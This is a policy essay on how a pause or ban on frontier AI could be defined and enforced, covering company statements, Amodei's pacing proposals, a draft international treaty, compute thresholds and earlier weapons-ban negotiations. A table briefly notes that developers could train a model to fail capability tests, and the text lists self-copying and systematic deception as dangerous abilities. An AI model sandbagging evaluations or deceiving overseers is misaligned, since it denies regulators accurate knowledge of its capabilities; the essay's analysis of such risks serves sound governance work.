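The polling figures for the Statement and for a simple pause are almost the same, although the Statement makes a more specific demand, a prohibition of unknown length with two conditions attached. This is weak evidence that support does not fall as proposals become more specific, because the polls date from different years and their organisers had different aims. Opinion may have turned against AI between the polls and hidden an effect of the wording. The Statement's figures also leave out nearly a third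 of the respondents, who presumably wanted something in between or had no opinion.

More importantly, both proposals were short, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting them. Alexander predicted that people who dislike AI enough to favour a ban would stop supporting it once it affected their laptops and gaming computers, or required their country to give up sovereignty to the UN. PauseAI's plan would be a natural test because it includes both a treaty for all UN members and possible limits on better chips. A pollster could show half of a sample the slogan and the other half the full plan, including who would enforce it and what people would have to give up. A politician could not tell from the published totals which restrictions voters would accept.

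### An option to slow down

By 2026 the leading AI companies had begun to use similar language, and people argued about what they meant. In June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a blog post about AI systems that help build their successors. The company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". News outlets around the world reported that it was urging a global pause, though it had asked only for the option. Asked on CNN about a slowdown, the co-founder Jack Clark said the company would keep building, but compared its position to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a colleague wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed".

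Campaigners for a ban accused both companies of using deliberately vague wording so that worried readers would see a promise while the companies went on as before. Others answered that wanting the ability to stop is different from wanting to stop now, and that neither position is unclear just because journalists confuse them. This seems right about the June post, which clearly made a modest request. But the post was vague about when the ability to stop should be used and who would decide, which Ball had also asked the campaigners.

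During the same argument, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), an essay comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories feared that companies would soon automate AI research and that progress would then become too fast for people to understand or control.

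The AI company employees who signed the statement asked for tools, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. But ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, said they had urged the government to slow the pace of AI. "Pace" is easy to misread because it can mean setting a speed or reducing one. The signatories also seem to have differed, although they signed the same sentence. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote of the "possible need for coordination mechanisms", while Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

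The White House responded to the companies' concerns with an accord, which Trump and six companies signed on the day he renamed AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

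### Amodei's second essay

Amodei had published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" that September, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes as a call for a slowdown in AI development. In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first and that people can build it safely. But he also argues that the industry must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, whereas the Statement's signatories want no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

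He proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development. He has not yet fully defined the speed limit. He writes that companies have long used AI for small improvements to their own work, while a future model might build its successor without any human involvement, and he wants "a principled way to draw a line" between the two. He suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve later ones.

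This is more exact than most of the campaigners' demands, since a regulator can count days. The difficulty is then deciding how much stronger a model must be to start the count. Amodei also wants governments to have the power to block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", through a well-defined administrative process. Like Oslo's "unacceptable harm", this standard is based on effects but includes no way to measure them, though he does name a body to apply it.

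Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed much of what the essay proposed but thought it did too little. He thinks disputed judgements about which models to block are unavoidable because the risks are so hard to assess, but he would still give governments the power to block them. His group estimated that the proposed waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, began by asking what it means to pace the frontier. He argues that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers far from adequate.

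Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this a delay, but StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called it a pause, even though Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland's group estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. The group expects this to matter more if Anthropic keeps to it.

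### The Manchester Compact

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on one principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He worried about AI that could improve itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute knew of no reliable proof that these methods would work on more powerful systems.

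Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

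None of the four guardrails prohibits any model or act, despite talk of a line in the sand, so the proposal needs no exit condition. This makes it easier to support than a ban, and harder to break. The phrase "what we want" also leaves open whose wishes count, which matters a good deal when the governments include those of the United States and China. A country could accept the principle of human control and still let its companies automate most of their research, as long as someone could switch the machines off.

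Some of this vagueness is acceptable for now, because Burnham has yet to persuade the other G20 members to discuss binding safeguards. In September 2026, under the American presidency, G20 ministers backed a US push to avoid new AI regulators. Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, told the meeting to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States could block a compact it disliked. Even if Burnham succeeds, the agreement will come after the deadline in the red lines call.

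Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces its own law, despite pressure from Parliament. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, so a government that wants the guardrails will write the first draft of what they require.

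## Attempts to write an AI ban precisely

Since 2023 a few researchers and lawyers have tried to write the definitions missing from public calls for a pause or prohibition. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably, and that the choice of term affects how well governments can enforce a law. An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), avoided this problem by measuring the computation that goes into a model. It proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed some of its principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

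### Four ways to define a banned AI

A drafter can define banned AI by the effects it could have on the world, its developers' intentions, the finished model's abilities, or the amount of computation used to train it. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that is about as capable as people across most mental tasks.

| The ban names | Example | What it might catch by mistake | How a developer could avoid it | When an inspector would know |
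|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome | AI that could cause human extinction | Any strong model, if the regulator is cautious | Dispute the forecast | Perhaps only after the harm |
| A purpose | Work intended to produce AGI | Theoretical papers that mention AGI | Describe the same work differently | At once, if the developer is open about it |
| A capability | A model that can copy itself to other computers without help | Programs that copy themselves harmlessly | Train the model to fail the test, or add the ability later | After training |
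| Training compute | Any training run above 10^24 FLOP | Large models for driving or medicine | Train more efficiently, or use more computation at run time | Before training starts |

The blogger TsviBT explored the purpose test in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024). He suggested, among other things, making it illegal to write an AGI, conspire to write one, or pay someone whose job description mentions making one. He did not expect perfect enforcement, but he thought a ban would still slow researchers down because they mostly want to publish their work and have society's approval.

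Such a law would be easy to apply to companies that announce superhuman AI as their goal, as several do. But they could comply by changing the announcement, as a laser company could rewrite its sales leaflet and sell the same laser. TsviBT foresaw a developer claiming to be building a general scientific tool that is good only at thinking. In the replies to *What could a policy banning AGI look like* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader recalled the American rules against exporting strong encryption, which made the export unlawful but did not prevent it.

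A capability test comes closest to measuring what people fear, but it can only be run on a model that already exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it. Testers can also miss an ability, since a new way of prompting an old model sometimes makes it perform much better.

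### A lawyer's objection to outcomes

In September 2025 a lawyer with a background in corporate law published *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* on LessWrong, criticising proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argued that if a law names only the final harm, nobody can apply it until that harm has happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to apply it. Other laws apply before any harm occurs. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has stolen any data, and American export rules punish anyone who supplies restricted software without a licence, whatever they intended.

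The post was partly an answer to TsviBT, who had asked how much of a problem a fuzzy definition of AGI is. Courts already rule on things nobody can observe directly. To convict someone of murder, a court must decide that the killer meant to kill and did not reasonably believe his life was in danger.

The lawyer replied that society survives a mistaken murder verdict but might not survive a mistake about AGI. Murderers also go to prison, whereas a ban on AGI would probably resemble the EU AI Act, where the penalties are mostly fines. Article 5 of that law forbids companies to sell or use certain systems, such as those that score citizens on their social behaviour, but it does not forbid building them. The lawyer expected AI companies to treat fines as a business cost and to go as far as the rules allowed, as multinationals do with tax.

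The objection is right about enforcement but overstates the logical problem, because the law can prohibit a danger, including AI that *could* cause extinction. TsviBT gave the example of a company founded to build a nuclear bomb and destroy a city, which the authorities would presumably close long before it obtained uranium. Proof is harder with AI. Everybody agrees on what a nuclear bomb does, but a regulator would have to convince a court that a particular unfinished model could end humanity, while the developer's experts testified that it could not. If the regulator could not prove this in time, the ban would be little better than one that applied only after the harm.

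The lawyer wanted bright-line rules against dangerous abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or systematically deceive people. Without such rules, the lawyer warned, policymakers would choose compute limits because they are easy to measure, and companies would find ways around them. But the lawyer's rules depend on testing a finished model, so they would take effect later than a compute limit.

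Several readers disagreed with parts of the post. One pointed out that most proposed bans already use limits on compute or chips. The lawyer conceded that the post's claim was too broad and was mainly about the versions campaigners use. Another reader mentioned the American ban on assault weapons, which had a simple name and a detailed statute. The lawyer agreed that a campaign did not need to recite the statute, but thought campaigners should have an answer when a legislator asks exactly what they want to prohibit.

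A third reader argued that the assault weapons law was precise about the wrong features. Much of it concerned how military a rifle looked, and it did not restrict more powerful hunting rifles. Precise wording does not help if the features it describes are a poor measure of the danger.

A reader working in Tokyo questioned whether bright lines were necessary. In this reader's experience, Japan's tax authority keeps its lines ambiguous and punishes companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but it is not bound by an answer that someone abuses. A company that cannot tell where the line is has a reason to stay well away from it. This approach depends on officials whom companies trust and fear. The lawyer doubted it would work in Europe and worried that companies would move their riskiest projects abroad.

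Another proposal was an exclusion list, which would count every system as AGI unless its developer could verify that it was incapable of being AGI. A critic objected that the same reasoning would make a glass of tap water a nuclear weapon, since water contains traces of deuterium, a fuel for fusion. Like the cluster munitions treaty, the proposal puts the burden of proof on the owner. But that treaty lists five physical features that an inspector can check, and nobody has such a list for AI.

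### What the nuclear treaties define

The lawyer's model was nuclear arms control. According to the post, nuclear treaties ban specific things with measurable limits rather than "whatever weapons might end humanity". Its examples are tests with any yield above zero, 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and delivery systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. None of these limits is in the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the treaty that bans nuclear tests.

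The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the five recognised nuclear powers to transfer "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", and forbids its other members to acquire them. It defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, but it does not define "nuclear weapon". Its drafters could have included a definition, because Latin American governments had just written one in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, signed in 1967. Article 5 of that treaty defines a nuclear weapon as any device "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" that also has features suited to war.

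The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "nuclear weapon", but this has caused little trouble because governments can recognize one. They have argued for decades about other words in the treaty. The United States keeps nuclear bombs on the territory of some allies, and critics say this breaks the rule against transferring weapons or "control" over them. The Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot* (2026) calls the legality of this practice an "intractable problem".

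The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. According to the State Department's analysis of Article I, which President Clinton sent to the U.S. Senate with the treaty in 1997, the United States decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems.

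The negotiators argued about numbers. Some of the nuclear powers wanted to keep very small tests, and the American idea of "zero" allowed a yield equal to four pounds of explosive, which China refused to accept. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the choice was between a true zero and a much higher limit. France came out for a complete ban on 10 August 1995, and Clinton followed a day later with "a true zero yield ban". The nuclear powers settled on this precise limit in the talks but left it out of the treaty, and the Arms Control Association notes that the zero-yield reading rests on the negotiating record.

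The kilogram figures are accounting units for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency calls them "significant quantities", and each is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. As the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the agency bases its inspection goals on them, and people often misread them as the minimum needed for a device. A country without nuclear weapons can lawfully own far more than 8 kilograms of plutonium if inspectors can account for it, and Japan owns tonnes. The IAEA said in its 2001 glossary of such terms that the document had no legal status. The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries.

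The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, would have been a better example for the lawyer's purpose. But the main nuclear treaties combine a broad prohibition with technical limits that experts set outside the treaty text. This still supports the lawyer's practical advice, because inspectors need numbers to do their work. It also suggests that the numbers can stay out of the treaty, where they would be slow to change.

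A deeper weakness of the comparison with AI is that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous AI, and the amount falls as methods improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous now as they were in 1970, so the inspectors' figure has lasted. One of the lawyer's readers wrote that "we don’t know the critical mass for the AGI", and that finding it by experiment might itself be the disaster.

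### A complete draft

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The institute has long argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise, and say that some details might belong outside the agreement, as in the nuclear system.

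Article II defines superintelligence by outcome, as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition explains why the agreement exists, but inspectors would not have to use it, so the lawyer's objection does not apply. A further clause provides that anyone who develops AI in breach of the training limits, without authorisation, "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. An inspector therefore has to prove only that somebody exceeded a limit.

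These limits count the total FLOP in a training run.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, only approved techniques, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

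The upper limit on training compute is lower than what some developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of 2025. People could keep using these models because developers had published many of them and nobody could recall the copies. The separate limit on further training would stop anyone from improving them much. A technical body could exempt activities such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology, so a developer of a large model would have to argue for an exception.

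The agreement would enforce these limits through chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would show what the chips were doing. The threshold of 16 is based on the training limits. Under the paper's assumptions about speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a small hidden cluster could not easily train a banned model. The paper predicts that intelligence agencies would find sites with 10,000 chips, but says that clusters of fewer than 100 may be very hard to locate.

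The chip limit would become less effective over time without limits on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, governments would have to divide the limit by three every year, from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two, and less than one after three. They would soon have to inspect home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

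Article VIII of the proposed agreement restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes research on better ways of training general models, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient chips. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. A division of the technical body would decide which projects to restrict. The proposal compares this division to the American agency that decides which nuclear information is secret.

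The rules on research are the least precise part of the draft, and the precise parts depend on them. A new method might help a medical model and a general one equally, and a researcher might not know which it helps until after the experiment. No definition could settle such questions in advance, so the draft would have an institution answer them, as the Japanese tax authority does for tax questions. To enforce the rules, governments would interview researchers, follow where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible.

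### Who could change it, and how it would end

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block a proposal to tighten or relax the rules. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval.

This arrangement answers Dean Ball's question about who would decide when a pause could end, but the conditions for ending it are much less definite. The agreement has "unlimited duration", and none of its articles contains a test for lifting it. The accompanying paper suggests conditions such as years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. It leaves the exact details "open to debate".

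A country could leave after twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Countries could not leave this agreement to obtain superintelligence in the way that Finland and the Baltic states could leave the landmine treaty to obtain mines. The paper acknowledges that the conditions go beyond the precedents it identifies, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

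Oddly, they cite the protocol on blinding lasers as an example of preventing the development of a new weapon, although it prohibits only use and transfer. They note that its wording would not stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident, and say their own agreement has to be stricter.

### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison depends on their forecast, since someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, or that several companies will have it, would weigh the certain harm of surveillance against a speculative benefit.

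Another objection is that AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves, so a short pause would be enough. The authors answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may not be trustworthy. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how long the research will take.

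Some critics might think the draft too permissive because it monitors the chips instead of destroying them. A government that broke the agreement could therefore move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but it would also end the useful work that existing AI does.

A more important problem is that the draft dates from August 2025. It controls training but mostly lets people run existing models, on the assumption that those models could not do much to advance AI research. The draft warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if governments waited until AI could automate such research. By late 2026 companies were using much stronger models in their own research, and Amodei was proposing a waiting period for that use. An agreement signed now would need stricter rules on running models than those in the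 draft.

The paper does not claim that governments are ready to sign. An appendix sets out a slower route in six stages, beginning with joint declarations and information exchanges between the United States and China. Training limits would come only in the third stage.

### How a fixed limit ages

Suppose that in March 2023 governments had banned all training runs larger than GPT-4's. OpenAI has not published the size of that run, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The table applies the threefold yearly improvement to that estimate.

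| Date | FLOP needed to match GPT-4 | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 100% |
| March 2024 | 7 × 10^24 | 33% |
| March 2025 | 2 × 10^24 | 11% |
| March 2026 | 7 × 10^23 | 4% |

Real models have followed this trend. The calculation gives 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP for December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 came out. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24, and the model was better than the original GPT-4. In 2025, its successor DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are well ahead of GPT-4 and used a quarter of the imagined limit or less.

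The limit would still have slowed the industry, because developers could not have combined better methods with much larger training runs. But it would not have kept AI at the level of GPT-4. By March 2026, after three years of improvements, a legal run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have matched a run about 27 times as large, or over 5 × 10^26 FLOP, using the methods of 2023.

By the same calculation, a model as good as GPT-4 would have fitted under the 10^24 limit in the institute's draft by about the end of 2025. If improvement continued at this rate, such a model would need only 10^22 FLOP by early 2030, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in a week without telling an inspector. The draft's research restrictions are supposed to stop this. The threefold figure is an average, and a single discovery can reduce the required computation by much more. The transformer, the design behind modern language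 models, is estimated to have cut it by a factor of seven.

Developers can also get better results from a model after training it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they use more computation per answer. A company could use a hundred times as much computation on every answer without increasing the training total.

One reader of *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* recalled that, about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, university researchers could teach an existing model to reason this way for less than $5,000. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $5,000 buys 2,500 hours, or about 9 × 10^21 FLOP at the speed the draft assumes. That is just under the level at which monitoring would begin. The draft would ban research into new methods of this kind, but a small training run using an already public method would need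 no approval.

### Compute thresholds already in law

Several governments already use compute thresholds, but none of these laws bans models that exceed them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

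| Law | Threshold | What developers must do above it | How the threshold can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | Report to the government | The Commerce Department could redefine it, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | The Commission can amend it, unless Parliament or the member states object |
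| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning | Publish safety information and report critical incidents, with extra duties for the largest companies | A state department recommends changes, and the legislature has to pass them |

A company that crosses one of these thresholds has to do more paperwork and testing, so a badly placed threshold does limited harm. A mistake in a ban could stop useful work or permit a catastrophe. The existing thresholds are therefore weak evidence that governments could agree on a prohibition, but they show how lawmakers deal with numbers that become outdated.

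Under the EU's law, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were all trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission could cover them only by designating them. Under the law, improvements in algorithms and hardware are also reasons to update the threshold.

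The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered a smaller model if the developer had spent more than $5 million training it on a covered model's outputs. Without the second rule, a developer could have copied most of a large model's ability into a model below the threshold.

The speed of revision matters for all these rules. If efficiency triples every year, a threshold that takes eighteen months to revise will be about five times too high by the time it changes. California's Department of Technology has to make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and the state's threshold will stay at 10^26 until the legislature passes another bill.

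## What the cases show when compared

Three of the six demands led to treaties that ban a weapon. The demand for a cloning treaty ended in a non-binding declaration, and the campaigns on autonomous weapons and frontier AI have not yet produced a binding rule.

| Case | Opening demand | Who wrote the definition, and when | Voting rule | Did the major powers join? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
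| Blinding lasers | No blinding as a method of warfare (broad, fairly clear) | The Pentagon, September 1995; negotiators widened it a month later | Consensus | Yes, though the United States waited until 2009 | Ban on use and transfer, 1995 |
| Landmines | A total ban on anti-personnel mines (broad, clear about most mines) | Austria, from late 1996 to March 1997 | Two-thirds, never used | Britain, France and Germany did; the United States, Russia, China and India did not | Ban on use, production, stockpiling and transfer, 1997 |
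| Cluster munitions | A ban on those "that cause unacceptable harm" (vague) | Austria drafted the structure in November 2007; negotiators in Dublin settled the exceptions in May 2008 | Two-thirds, never used | As for landmines | Ban on use, production, stockpiling and transfer, 2008 |
| Human cloning | Rival demands to ban reproductive cloning only, or all cloning of human embryos (both clear) | Each camp had its own draft, and neither prevailed | Majority, though many delegates wanted consensus | No treaty to join | Non-binding declaration, 2005 |
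| Autonomous weapons | A ban on "killer robots" (vague) | Government experts, September 2026, drawing on a US definition of 2012 | Consensus | No treaty to join | A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 |
| Frontier AI | A pause, or a ban on superintelligence (vague) | No government; researchers published a full draft in November 2025 | None, as treaty talks have not begun | No treaty to join | No binding ban |

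### Vagueness at each stage

The wording of the opening demand is a poor predictor of whether a treaty follows. Campaigners on lasers, mines and cloning made fairly clear demands, and two of the three led to a treaty. The demands on cluster munitions, autonomous weapons and AI were vague, and only the one on cluster munitions led to a treaty. Clear demands have a small apparent advantage, which will disappear if the talks on autonomous weapons produce a binding protocol in 2028.

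The demands were also vague in different ways. Everyone in Oslo in 2007 could name a cluster bomb that surely caused "unacceptable harm", and the argument was about the newest models. Diplomats who discussed killer robots in 2014 disagreed even about the central examples. Negotiators can settle an uncertain boundary by arguing about one model at a time, as they did with the M85 bomblet. This is much harder when they have no agreed example to start from, as with killer robots and superintelligence.

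The negotiating mandates match the results better. Delegates to the final talks on lasers, mines and cluster munitions knew they were there to write a binding rule. Governments never agreed on a mandate for a cloning treaty, and the CCW's new mandate on autonomous weapons leaves the legal status of the result to be decided later. Cluster munitions are the best test, because Norway's process had a firm mandate and produced a treaty, while the parallel talks in the CCW had a looser mandate and did not.

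A firm mandate may be partly a result of political support, though, because governments agree to one when they already want a treaty. The states most opposed to a ban on cluster munitions stayed away from the Oslo process but took part in the CCW.

Vague words in the final text rarely stopped states from adopting it. States adopted the landmine treaty without specifying how many mines they could keep for training or setting a clear rule on tilt rods, and they disputed both points later. The cloning declaration lost votes over its wording because it offered governments no binding rule in return.

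Defining the technology early did not guarantee a treaty either, though a definition may have been necessary for autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Macdonald predicted in 2017 that states would almost certainly need to define these weapons before they could ban them. The definition did come first, by eleven weeks, but states still would not agree to negotiate a protocol.

### One conference, two weapons

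The 1995 CCW review conference provides the closest natural comparison. The same governments, meeting in the same city under the same consensus rule, banned blinding lasers and deadlocked on landmines within three weeks.

The number of states that declared support for a ban doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. Thirty-seven states backed a laser ban when the conference opened, and by its end the following May more than 40 said they favoured a total ban on anti-personnel mines. Far fewer were prepared to press for a total mine ban at the conference.

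Differences in definition explain little of why blinding lasers were banned before landmines. Delegates defined both weapons by purpose, using "specifically designed" for lasers and "primarily designed" for mines. If anything, lasers were harder to define, because a laser weapon and a laser rangefinder can both destroy an eye, while an ordinary landmine is hard to mistake for anything else. If clarity made bans possible, mines should have been banned first. The definition did determine how much the laser protocol covered.

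Military value is a better explanation. Pentagon officials found no requirement for blinding lasers but insisted that they needed mines in Korea, although some soldiers doubted it. Docherty quotes General Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the US Marine Corps, who knew of no occasion in Korea, Southeast Asia, Panama or the Gulf War when American mines had really channelled the enemy into a trap. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 1993 that anti-personnel mines were a minor system used mainly to protect anti-tank minefields. But commanders can still find it hard to give up a weapon of doubtful value if they have built their plans around it.

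Stockpiles made the landmine ban much harder to carry out than the laser ban. Horowitz and Macdonald estimate that the world had about 100 million stockpiled landmines in the 1990s. An army that gave up mines had to destroy its stock, find a substitute and retrain its soldiers, while the US Army could give up its LCMS lasers by cancelling a contract.

Mines had maimed people for decades, which gave the campaign against them photographs and witnesses, but by then armies used them routinely. Blinding lasers had hardly any victims, but no army depended on them. Because any state at the conference could block the result, armies' reliance on a weapon mattered more than the harm it had done.

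Lasers differed from mines in military value, stockpiles and timing, so we cannot tell from these two cases which difference mattered most. Autonomous weapons provide a little more evidence. When the CCW took them up in 2014, there were few of them and almost no known victims, as with lasers, but armies wanted them, and the talks have not produced a ban. This suggests that military value is the most important of the three when any state can object. Docherty's account of biological weapons is consistent with this. The US military had given them up by 1969, partly because they were slow and hard to control, and governments adopted a convention against them in 1972.

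Sixteen months after the review conference ended, governments banned mines completely. Mines had not become noticeably less useful, so military value cannot explain the ban. The main changes were the voting rule and the states taking part. Canada's process did not need the agreement of Russia or China, so their objections could no longer prevent a treaty, though neither joined it.

### An illustration with ten states

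A hypothetical example can separate the effect of the voting rule from that of the wording. Suppose ten states negotiate over a weapon that comes in several variants. Four want to ban every variant, and three want to ban only the worst. Two would accept a ban on the worst variants if it exempted models they own. One wants no binding rule. A two-thirds majority requires seven votes.

Much depends on whether the four states that want a full ban will accept less. The table counts the votes both ways.

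| Proposed text | Votes if the four accept a partial ban | Votes if the four refuse anything but a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on every variant | 4 | 4 |
| Ban on the worst variants | 7 | 3 |
| Ban on the worst variants, with exemptions | 9 | 5 |
| Voluntary guidelines | 10 | 6 |

Under a consensus rule, only the voluntary guidelines can pass, and only if the four are willing to settle for them. Under a two-thirds rule, if the four are somewhat flexible, seven states can ban the worst variants without the agreement of the other three. The seven might still add the exemptions to gain two more members. The 1997 landmine conference refused a similar trade with the United States.

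If the four hold out, no text passes under either rule, although nine of the ten states want some kind of ban. The cloning talks ended in much the same way, even though states agreed on banning reproductive cloning.

Suppose a sponsor first asks the states to endorse a ban on variants "that cause unacceptable harm", without naming them. The four states can read this as every variant, the three as the worst ones, and the two as everything except their own models, so nine states sign. If only signatories may vote, a two-thirds majority is then six votes instead of seven.

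A full ban still has only four votes. But if a new field study persuades two of the three moderate states that every variant is dangerous, the ban gets six votes and passes. In a vote of all ten states, the same six would have been one short. If the ban passes, the two owners must either accept a treaty that bans their models or walk out of a process they publicly endorsed. Britain was in roughly this position over the M85 by the time of the Dublin conference.

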